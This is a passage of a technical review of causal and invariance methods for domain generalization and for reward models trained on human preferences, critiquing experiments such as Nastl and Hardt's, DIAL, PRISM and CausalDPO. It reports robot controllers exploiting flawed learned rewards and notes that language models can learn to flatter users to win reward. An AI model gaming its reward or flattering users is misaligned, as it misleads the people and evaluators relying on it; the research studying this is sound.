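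| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, tuned each over 50 trials, and picked the best ones by their accuracy in the home domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the home and new domains, up to statistical error. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set in all 16.

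These differences vary widely in size. On the diabetes task, all the plotted results for the new domain are within about one percentage point of each other, including those of a rule that always predicts the more common answer. On the income task, they span about twenty points. In seven tasks, models based on the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer.

In seven tasks, the causal model lost significantly more accuracy than the model with every feature when moved to a new domain. It lost less in only one, hospital mortality, where it was predicting the more common answer. Adding features caused by the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features. This is surprising because in two of those tasks, a model using only the features caused by the outcome did extremely badly in the new domain.

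The automatic methods did no better than the hand-picked feature sets. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM, the risk extrapolation method REx and three related methods. None of these five methods improved on an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. ICP found causes in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt knew they had probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models to see whether this mattered. They removed each causal feature in turn, added features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset beat the full set of features. The exceptions were all in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set there lacked the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of getting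 the answer right, yet leaving it out improved accuracy in the new domain.

### Were the chosen causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that this experiment did not meet the theory's main condition. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and full models, they examined Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. Many features labelled causal were among those whose relation changed most. In the income task, for example, the relation changed strongly for both place of birth and race. For many features without a causal label, the relation hardly changed, so using them gave a model more information without making it less stable across domains.

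They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some features, or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the outcome. The plots can't show which explanation is right, because they take features one at a time, while the theory guarantees stability only when all the causes are considered together. A genuine cause can appear unstable because another cause is missing, as accuracy did earlier when ICP left out brevity.

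Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their point with simulated data, generated by

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for several features the paper calls non-causal, a and b are fixed weights, and s controls the shift. One linear regression used x alone and another used x and r. Both were trained with s at 1, then tested with s at 1 and at −1. The regression on x and r did better when s stayed at 1, and the regression on x alone did better when s changed to −1.

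It is easy to work out how large the shift has to be. Suppose x and r are uncorrelated and b·r has variance 1. The mean squared errors are then

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²

causal feature only: 1 + s²

At s = 1 these are 1 and 2, and at s = −1 they are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = ½, so dropping r helps only if the relation between r and y loses more than half its strength.

The formula shows why stability matters but reveals little about causes. If it is read as a structural equation, r is also a cause of y, with an effect that changes between domains. The causal regression performs better at s = −1 because x is stable, and it would also do so if x were a stable effect of y.

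### Tests that cannot show a difference

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the new one. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it is evidence that a benchmark is a poor test of whether spurious features do harm. Some other researchers have taken it as evidence that these features do little harm in practice.

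The earlier example with normally distributed features can illustrate this, with accuracy as before and warmth as the only spurious feature. Mean warmth among satisfied users is 2 on the home platform, 1.5 on a slightly cooler platform and −2 among the polite complainers. Each row of the table is a model with a weight of 1 on accuracy and the weight shown on warmth. The other columns give the share of judgements the model predicts correctly.

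| Weight on warmth | Home platform | Slightly cooler platform | Polite complainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 96.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 9.0% |

A researcher who tested these models on the cooler platform would find accuracy on the line, with the invariant model (first row) in last place, and conclude that relying on warmth is safe. Only testing on the polite complainers would reveal what is wrong with the other models. Ordinary training can lose even if warmth doesn't reverse. The model in the bottom row, the best one for the home platform, falls behind the invariant model once mean warmth drops below 0.62, less than a third of its original value.

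A suitable benchmark therefore needs a shift that makes models relying on the spurious feature do worse in the new domain than models that ignore it. Salaudeen and colleagues derive exact conditions for such a shift and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. But most of the leading datasets they examined, including many from DomainBed and WILDS, show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change the relations between variables.

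Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model would tend to miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, the people it is meant to help. The article also reports spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million comments from news sites.

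Even a dataset that shows accuracy on the line overall may contain such cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher home accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up over half of the test set. A search for exceptions will always turn up a few by chance, but they report that the examples in each group are similar in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

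If researchers keep only the benchmarks on which ordinary training does badly, invariance methods will look useful, but the results won't show how often such shifts occur. There is at least a specific reason to expect these shifts for reward models, because training a language model to get users to thank it can itself weaken or reverse the relation between warmth and accuracy.

### Hidden confounders

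In *When Shift Happens* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of ordinary training. They argue that domains usually differ in their *hidden confounders*, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, each US state has its own economic policies, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between income and food stamps then differs between states, even if income does affect who receives them.

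In one simulation, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but environments with higher values of the feature have lower outcomes overall. A regression on the pooled data wrongly estimates that the outcome falls as the feature rises, and IRM and V-REx give similar results. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's mean, to the regression recovers the right direction.

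Their general explanation uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They split the information that a prediction carries about the outcome into these parts:

- *conditional informativeness*: how much the model's features reveal about the outcome once the environment is known
- *residual*: how much of the features' information about the outcome the prediction fails to use
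- *label shift* and *feature shift*: how much the outcomes, and the features, differ between environments
- *variation*: how much the features differ between environments among cases with the same outcome
- *concept shift*: how much the outcomes differ between environments among cases with the same features

The information in the prediction equals

conditional informativeness − residual + ½ (label shift + feature shift − variation − concept shift)

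In this account, IRM is meant to reduce variation. Reddy and colleagues claim that the bracketed term is zero when a hidden confounder affects both features and outcome, and causation between features and outcome runs only one way. A developer should then maximize conditional informativeness and minimize the residual, which means learning what the features indicate in each environment instead of looking for one rule that fits all environments.

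The formula is correct, but the bracket is not always zero. Suppose one platform has more demanding users, who get more accurate replies but judge them more harshly, and the two effects cancel. Judgements then have the same distribution on every platform. Label shift is therefore zero, but concept shift is nonzero because the demanding users give lower marks to equally accurate replies. The proof, however, requires label shift to be at least as large as concept shift in such cases.

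The paper's estimates of concept shift are also impossibly high, at about 1.9 to 2.1 on seven of eight datasets. The outcomes in these tasks are all yes-or-no, and nothing can carry more than one bit of information about such an outcome. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that hidden confounding is widespread.

The table gives average accuracy (%) in new domains for each of Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the largest error.

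| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Standard network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With all features, IRM is more than eight points behind a standard network. The slides for the conference talk show a wider gap, 65.5% against 80.9%. But the figures in the table average five random settings per method, and IRM's performance depends heavily on its penalty weight. IRM is also 12 points behind in the training domains, 71.2% against 83.6%, so its deficit exists even without a shift. Nastl and Hardt, who did tune their methods, found IRM roughly level with ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

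The columns also qualify Nastl and Hardt's conclusion. XGBoost gains almost seven points from the causal set to the arguably causal one, but only 0.3 from there to all features, and three of the five methods get slightly worse in that last step. The theory requires all the causes, so it gives little reason to expect good results from a cautious list of four or five. The arguably causal set comes closer to meeting that requirement. It does about as well as using all features, but no better, although the theory gave reason to hope it would.

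### Weak methods, easy tests or a false premise

These results have three possible explanations. The methods may fail to find stable features that exist, the tests may lack the shifts that make unstable features harmful, or the causes may act differently in different domains.

Experiments with artificial spurious features are the best evidence about these methods, because the researcher knows that a stable alternative exists and that the shift is harmful. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added such features to medical data. The specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was so extreme that ordinary training did worse than chance in the new domain, and even then they fell far short of a model trained without the spurious feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested IRM on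 a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69.0% accuracy, IRM 72.0%, and a model that saw only gray images 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0%, and 93.0%. In both cases, IRM closed less than half of the gap between ordinary training and the gray-image model.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that label noise makes ordinary training rely more on spurious features, and that the specialized methods resist this in simulations. But the advantage did not reliably carry over to real benchmarks. So the methods are weak, apart from any fault in the benchmarks. This is discouraging for reward models, because human ratings are noisy too.

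Nastl and Hardt picked the causal features by hand, so weak methods for finding causes cannot explain why those features did badly. Easy tests could explain it, since ignoring a useful feature lowers accuracy wherever that feature stays useful. But a model built on the true causes should then still have similar accuracy in training and new domains, and the causal models did not. In Reddy and colleagues' figures, XGBoost with only the causal features falls from 81.2% in training domains to 69.9% in new ones, a loss of 11.3 points, compared with 8.2 points when it uses every feature.

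A loss of this kind is what we would expect if the causes act differently in the new domain, but it doesn't prove that they do. Some causes may be missing from the list, or the new domain may contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, which lowers accuracy even if the rule stays the same. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would not be surprised by such a loss, because they see no reason to expect a cause to have the same effect everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

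## What happened when these methods were applied to human preference data?

Nastl and Hardt's models only had to predict outcomes. A reward model's task is harder because developers also train another system to get high scores from it.

### Accurate reward models, failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robots that had to reach a target with an arm, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch a patient's itch. Instead of asking human raters, they used each task's known true reward to pick the better of two recorded runs. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 of these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained one controller to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

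| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad controllers than for the good ones, for example 277 to 124 in the feeding task. The bad controllers had therefore learned to get high learned reward, and the fault was in the reward model.

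In almost all the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the patient's face from the front. The reward model learned to favor a low *signed* distance between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance. Signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The model learned the wrong rule for positions missing from the data, even though the spoon's position relative to the mouth is a cause of the reward. Removing irrelevant features from the model's input didn't help.

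In the reaching task, removing them helped a lot. Runs with fast-moving joints happened to have slightly higher rewards in the data, so the model gave joint speed a small positive weight. The controller then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any recorded run, which earned a high learned reward without reaching anything. The same thing could happen with warmth in the running example.

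The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only a few hundred runs, since 324 runs can form exactly that many pairs. The large number of comparisons therefore doesn't imply a large number of situations.

Tien and colleagues also varied the quality of the data. When the simulated rater made random errors, or skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect rater, but the controllers trained on it did far worse. When the reward model had no information about whether food was still on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A controller that lacked the same information succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. Penalizing the controller for leaving the training data made its performance worse, because it learned to exploit the penalty too.

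*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion*. The robot experiments don't show how often it happens with real raters, because a formula made all the choices. But they do test the reward models against a shift that nobody picked in advance, whereas most tests of reward models for text use shifts that the researchers chose.

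### Preferences as potential outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyze reward models for text with the *potential outcomes* framework, which statisticians use for drug trials. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, but researchers can observe only one. For preference data, the treatment is a prompt with two replies, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair of replies, but the dataset records only one or a few of these choices, so the reward model has to predict the rest.

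Four assumptions make this possible:

1. *Consistency*: the choice on record is the one the rater would make when shown that prompt and those replies.
2. *No hidden confounding*: which texts a rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would choose.
3. *Latent sufficiency*: a set of hidden features of the texts determines their rewards.
4. *Overlap*: every combination of the prompt's features and the two replies' features has a positive probability of appearing in the data.

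Together, these assumptions let a developer predict the choice about an unrated text from the average choice about rated texts with the same features. If there is no hidden confounding, the raters who judged those texts are a fair sample of all raters, so their average choice represents the average across all raters.

The second assumption fails easily when users write their own prompts. Suppose medical specialists choose the more detailed of two replies 80% of the time, and other people choose it 30% of the time. If specialists write 90% of the questions about rare diseases, the detailed reply will be chosen 75% of the time in the data on that topic. But if one user in five is a specialist, users as a whole would choose it only 40% of the time. A developer can correct for this by modeling specialists and other users separately. Overlap must then hold within each group, so some of the other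 users have to judge replies to specialists' questions.

This approach requires the data to contain every combination of features that will matter, and the raters to represent the people whose preferences the developer wants to predict. Invariance methods instead extend a relation from a few environments to others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments might allow weaker ones.

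### How much missing overlap costs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment varies the amount of overlap. It uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which AI-generated scores rate each reply from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the reward as ¼ of the truthfulness score plus ¾ of the instruction-following score, and labeled the reply with the higher reward in each comparison as preferred. They then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on 15,000 comparisons, without giving the models the scores.

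The training sets differed in how often the more truthful reply also followed instructions better. The table's second column gives the share of training pairs in which the two qualities favor different replies. This share is approximate because it comes from a formula in the paper that assumes normally distributed scores. The last two columns give accuracy on new pairs like those in training and on pairs in which the two qualities always conflict.

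| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy, similar pairs | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary held-out test would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy on similar pairs drops by only 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom, compared with 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. Conflicting pairs are harder even in the top row, where the gap is 4.8 points, so lack of overlap explains only about half of the 9.8-point gap in the bottom row. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is closest to ordinary data.

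The reward formula uses both qualities, so neither is spurious, and a method that removes spurious features would have nothing to remove. The model's difficulty is telling the two causes apart and learning how much each one counts. It can learn this mainly from pairs in which the two qualities conflict.

The second experiment uses a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. In one part, people wrote ordinary requests and judged which reply was more helpful. In the other, they tried to elicit harmful replies and judged which reply was less harmful. An extended version of the dataset adds an artificial label for the other objective to every pair of replies, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could choose what share of the 30,000 training examples had matching prompts and objectives, such as a harmful request with replies judged for harmlessness.

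They compared three reward models:

- The *base* model receives the rater's objective as an additional input.
- The *multihead* model computes one representation of the text and passes it to a separate scoring function for each objective.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training also adjusts the representation to make the guess fail, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

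The table shows accuracy on mismatched examples, such as harmful requests judged for helpfulness.

| Matching examples in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With some overlap, the causally motivated designs help. The adversarial model does about as well with 10% mismatched examples as the base model with 30%. Without overlap, all three models score below 55%, and the adversarial model does worst, although it is the most accurate on matching examples (68.4%). No design can recover how people who care about helpfulness would judge harmful requests if the data contain no such judgements. Replacing 3,000 of the 30,000 matching examples with mismatched ones raises the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than any change of design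 in the table.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the shift in advance. In the second, the models also received each rater's objective, which a developer usually wouldn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their objectives from other information about them. They mainly recommend deliberately varying the features of replies when collecting data, instead of recording whatever comparisons happen to arise.

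### Transfer to a target chosen in advance

When a developer knows where the reward model will be used but has no judgements from there, unlabelled text from that setting may help. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL, which needs labelled comparisons from a *source* domain and unlabelled text from a *target* domain. A language model turns each prompt and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score. DIAL trains the model to

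minimize (Bradley-Terry penalty on source comparisons) + (distance between source and target embeddings)

The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. A second network estimates it from differences between the two sets of embeddings, while the language model learns to remove those differences. The method is therefore meant to keep the distribution of the embeddings invariant, whereas IRM is meant to keep the relation between features and judgements invariant.

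Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four transfers with Gemma-2b, a small open language model. The table compares DIAL with ordinary training on the source comparisons and with training on target labels, which DIAL doesn't use. The first two rows average the results for three Reddit forums. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the correlation between the model's scores and the essays' ratings.

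| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Tidy posts to messy ones | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

In the first row, DIAL does as well as training on target labels. But Wu and Choudhury machine-translated the English posts to create the Korean, Thai and Chinese data, so the preferences are the same as in English. They made the tidy posts by having a language model rewrite messy ones. In the third row, both domains come from the same dataset. These three tests show that DIAL can cope with a change of wording or a shortage of labels, but they don't test whether people's judgements stay the same.

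The last row is the most demanding because the task changes from rating fragments of arguments to rating whole essays. There, DIAL closes less than a fifth of the gap to training on target labels. It does slightly worse at ranking the essays than a simpler method that adds ordinary text prediction on the preferred source replies (0.556 against 0.562).

Wu and Choudhury also state a bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

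Here K limits how fast the reward can change as the text changes, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target texts. The same true reward function applies in both domains, so the bound covers covariate shift but not concept shift. It also covers only that target domain.

Even for that target, the bound doesn't guarantee that the training works. Training can't change the distance between two sets of texts, so DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. That distance can fall to zero even when preferred replies in one language are matched with rejected replies in the other. Suppose the embedding is a single number, +1 for preferred English replies and −1 for rejected ones. If preferred Korean replies get −1 and rejected ones +1, the two distributions of embeddings are identical, but a model that gets almost every English comparison right will get almost every Korean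 one wrong. This didn't happen in the experiments, perhaps because pretraining had already given translations of the same text similar embeddings, but DIAL's objective doesn't rule it out.

### Removing shortcuts that somebody has listed

Developers often don't know the target, but they do know some bad habits of reward models, such as favoring long or flattering replies. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call these habits *shortcuts* and try to remove several at once. Their method, PRISM, measures each reply's length, variety of vocabulary and tone. It also asks GPT-4o to rate qualities such as flattery. For each pair, it then calculates K, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the two replies are alike on all these measures. The objective is to minimize

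average of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each measure)

where σ turns a score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability.

K requires a slightly larger difference in scores when the replies are alike, so the model learns more from pairs that shortcuts can't explain. The effect is small. If the preferred reply scores 2.0 and the other 0.8, the largest λ₁ that Ye and colleagues use, 0.1, increases the gradient on the scores by about 8% when K is 1. The last term penalizes any correlation between the reward and the listed measures.

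PRISM uses a list of shortcuts in place of several environments. However, its last term penalizes legitimate correlations along with spurious ones. If longer replies really are better on average because they are more complete, even a perfectly accurate reward model's scores would correlate with length and be penalized. The qualities that GPT-4o rates include creativity and helpfulness, so if the penalty applies equally to all the measures, it discourages the model from rewarding helpful replies.

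Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on two public benchmarks that differ from its training data. On RewardBench, which has comparisons in four categories, PRISM scored 87.8% and the best competing method, GRM, scored 87.0%. They report 83.6% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training with the same base model, but the four category scores they list for it average 84.7%, so PRISM's gain over that baseline appears to be about three points rather than four. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle changes of content and style, PRISM averaged 71.0% and the runner-up 70.1%, but the competing models were trained on different data. PRISM scored 46.9% on the benchmark's hard pairs, which is worse than guessing and lower than five of the other twelve models.

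The reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, so PRISM did remove the shortcuts on its list. This result is little evidence about shortcuts that nobody has listed. The paper's generalization bound gives no assurance about them either, because, like the standard theorem, it has no term for a difference between training and deployment.

A developer can also use the training data to counter shortcuts, by editing replies so that only one attribute changes. If the developer pairs an answer with a padded version that has the same content and labels the pair a tie, the Bradley-Terry penalty is smallest when both get the same score, so the model learns to give padding no value. If another edit inserts a factual error without changing the length, and the developer labels the original as the winner, the model learns to reward accuracy. These edits create overlap that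 the original data lacked.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention two approaches of this kind. Butcher (2024) used pairs of replies that differ in a chosen attribute to counter spurious correlations. Liu and others (2025) treated features of a reply unrelated to the prompt as spurious, and added artificial training data to cancel their influence. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, Liu and others' method scored 84.2% on RewardBench, slightly below ordinary training. The two used different base models, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

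The assumption behind the second approach is also doubtful. People may value politeness whatever the question is, in which case the method would remove a real cause of their judgements. Edits by a language model can also change attributes other than the intended one, as the tests in *RATE* showed. Like PRISM, edited pairs protect only against shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

### Groups that nobody labelled

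Some researchers try to avoid listing shortcuts or naming a target by letting an algorithm sort the data into groups. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, do this while training a language model on the scores of an ordinary reward model. A classifier splits the conversations into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The language model then learns to

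maximize (average reward) − β · (variance of the groups' average rewards)

and the two steps alternate. This is the idea behind V-REx, with rewards in place of errors. Zheng and colleagues also change the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, so that it weighs less on conversations where the model is doing badly.

The researchers started from Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared their method with standard ones. The main baseline was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model. GPT-4 judged which of two replies was better, and human judges gave similar results. The first two columns of the table show how often the method won and lost against PPO, and the last two show the same without the group term. The remaining comparisons were ties.

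| Prompts | Wins | Losses | Wins, no group term | Losses, no group term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4% | 25.9% | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| Ordinary requests | 29.5% | 6.7% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| Posts to summarize | 34.1% | 17.7% | 29.3% | 24.4% |

The group term clearly helps on these prompts, which resemble the training data. On harmful requests, the method did no better than *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The method won 29.6% of its matchups against DPO and lost 29.5%.

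Zheng and colleagues also tested their method out of distribution, using harmful requests from another dataset and news articles instead of Reddit posts. It still outperformed the alternatives, and in most comparisons it won more often than it had on the original data. It lost to PPO without any penalty 32.2% of the time on Reddit posts and 12.8% on news articles. The training did not use the new datasets, so this is a fairer test of an unfamiliar setting than DIAL's. However, they compared the method with and without the group term only on familiar prompts, so the results don't show whether that term caused the advantage on unfamiliar ones.

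Comparing average rewards between groups of prompts is also a problem, because preference data don't set a zero point for the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a medical question would fit the human choices equally well, but it would change the groups and the variance penalty. The method also doesn't correct the reward model. If the reward model overrates flattery, the language model can keep the penalty low by flattering everyone equally.

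*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to product recommendations, using people's past choices as preference data, such as which item a user clicked and which they passed over. The researchers observe that DPO makes a language model recommend popular items even more often. They argue that DPO amplifies any feature that the setting in which people chose made more common among preferred items.

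Zhao and colleagues' method, CausalDPO, groups the examples in each training batch by the similarity of their embeddings and treats the clusters as environments. It then adds a penalty to the DPO objective when the distribution of the model's outputs differs between clusters. The researchers tested it on shifts in item popularity, shifts over time, shifts in which items users were shown, and mixtures of these. They chose these shifts in advance, but the algorithm doesn't require anyone to specify which one will occur.

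The table shows how often the correct item was among the model's top ten recommendations, compared with the best of eight other methods.

| Dataset and shift | Best other method | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, popularity | 1.02% | 1.53% |
| MovieLens, time | 0.55% | 0.61% |
| Book-Crossing, exposure | 0.59% | 0.64% |

CausalDPO also comes first on the other three measures for each dataset. The relative gains look large because the success rates are low. On Yelp, a 50% gain means about five more successes per thousand attempts. For MovieLens, the paper reports an average gain of 24%, but that figure matches a comparison with just one competing method. Compared with the best competing method on each measure, the average gain is about 16%.

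Forcing the outputs to have the same distribution in every cluster can also remove real differences. The Yelp clusters correspond roughly to item popularity. If choices among obscure restaurants are harder to predict, a well-calibrated model's outputs should differ between popular and obscure restaurants, but the penalty discourages that difference.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a generalization bound, which limits the largest gap between true and measured error over the *training* environments. One of its terms is B · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training environments and δ is the chance that the bound fails. At δ = 5%, this term alone exceeds B if there are fewer than eight environments, and reducing it to a tenth of B takes 738. Another term grows with the distance between the training environments and the new ones. CausalDPO's penalty only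 reduces differences among the training clusters, and a developer can't measure their distance from a new environment without data from it.

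## What causes a human rating, and is that what people value?

Whether an invariance method can improve a reward model depends on how the ratings came about. Ordinary training already finds the right rule in some cases but never will in others. But even a method that finds every cause of a rating only predicts ratings, so it reproduces any bias that raters share.

### Three causal graphs

In the simplest case, the rater reads the same text that the model sees and judges it by a fixed rule:

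**Graph 1:** text → rating

Platforms then differ only in which texts they supply, which is covariate shift.

In the second case, something hidden affects both the text and the rating:

**Graph 2:** text → rating, with purpose → text and purpose → rating

For example, a student revising for an exam and one who is just curious will word their questions differently, and may judge the same answer differently.

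In the third case, the model's input includes effects of the judgement:

**Graph 3:** reply → judgement → next message, where the model sees both the reply and the next message

This happens in the running example, where the warmth of the user's next message reflects what the user thought. A reward model that sees only a prompt and a reply avoids this problem because both come before the rating.

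*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary training (ERM) with IRM under each graph. For graph 1, it assumes that the average rating of any text is the same in every environment, that every environment covers the full range of possible texts, and that the true rule is among the candidates. Both methods then find the true rule with similar amounts of data. With a million candidate rules and a 5% chance of failure, the main term in IRM's data requirement is only 4% larger than ERM's. IRM has no advantage because the best rule based on the whole text is already invariant.

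Under graphs 2 and 3, ERM keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data, while IRM approaches the causal rule. The theorem for this case assumes squared error, the linear setting of Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, and rating noise with the same variance everywhere. The training environments must also differ enough from one another, which requires at least as many environments as the input has dimensions.

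The learner also has to search a finite set of linear rules that contains the right one. Halving the permitted distance from the right weights takes about 16 times as much data. Ahuja and colleagues extend the result to ratings that are a polynomial function of the causes, but the number of environments then grows as a power of the input's size. For ten inputs and a cubic rule, that is on the order of a thousand environments. (In an erratum, they say that they corrected an error in the proof of the linear result and that the main findings still hold.)

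The linear setting requires the noise to be independent of the causal features, which rules out much of graph 2. The hidden purpose may affect the noise and the non-causal features, but not the causal ones. The medical specialists described earlier violate this condition, because they care more about detail and their questions also get more detailed replies.

IRM helps in even fewer cases when users compare pairs of replies. Suppose tired users write curt questions and mark every reply down by the same amount. IRM could learn to ignore curtness when predicting individual ratings. But tiredness lowers both ratings in a pair equally, so it doesn't affect which reply the user picks, and there is nothing for IRM to correct. A hidden purpose usually affects these choices only if it changes how much weight the user gives to some feature, as with the specialists. That feature is then a cause whose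 effect differs between people, so a rule based on it need not be invariant.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest fixing this during data collection by giving raters randomly chosen prompts instead of their own. A rater's purpose then no longer affects which text they judge. Raters may still disagree, but the people who judge one kind of text no longer differ systematically from those who judge another.

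### Testing the three graphs

Ahuja and colleagues tested their theory on the original Colored MNIST and three new versions of it. For graph 1, they colored the digits at random and then mostly kept those whose color matched the label. For graph 2, a hidden variable affected both color and label. Graph 3 was the original experiment, in which the label affects color. The fourth version combined a hidden common cause with an effect of the label, and its results resembled those for graph 3. In all four versions, the link between color and label reversed in the test environment. The table gives test error (%) after training on 1,000 or 60,000 images.

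| Source of the link | ERM, 1,000 | IRM, 1,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (graph 1) | 47.3 | 42.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Hidden common cause (graph 2) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Effect of the label (graph 3) | 78.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 32.8 |

The results fit the theory. Under graph 1, more data helped both methods about equally. Under the other two graphs, more data hardly helped ERM but greatly improved IRM, which needed at least 10,000 images to outperform ERM. Under graph 2, IRM still did only slightly better than guessing, although a rule that ignores color would have an error of 25%.

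The experiment also avoided the tuning problem that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found. Ahuja and colleagues chose IRM's penalty weight using the training environments, but all four candidates were 10,000 or more, so they could not have chosen one weak enough to make IRM behave like ERM. A developer who doesn't already know that color is misleading would have less reason to rule out small weights.

In an imaginary dialogue at the end of the paper, one character suggests that many DomainBed datasets are close to graph 1. People labelled the images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label should be stable as long as similar people labelled each domain. That would help explain why IRM did no better than ordinary training on DomainBed. The same reasoning applies to a reward model that sees everything the raters saw, if the raters are similar across environments. In that case, the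 developer has more to gain from varied data than from IRM.

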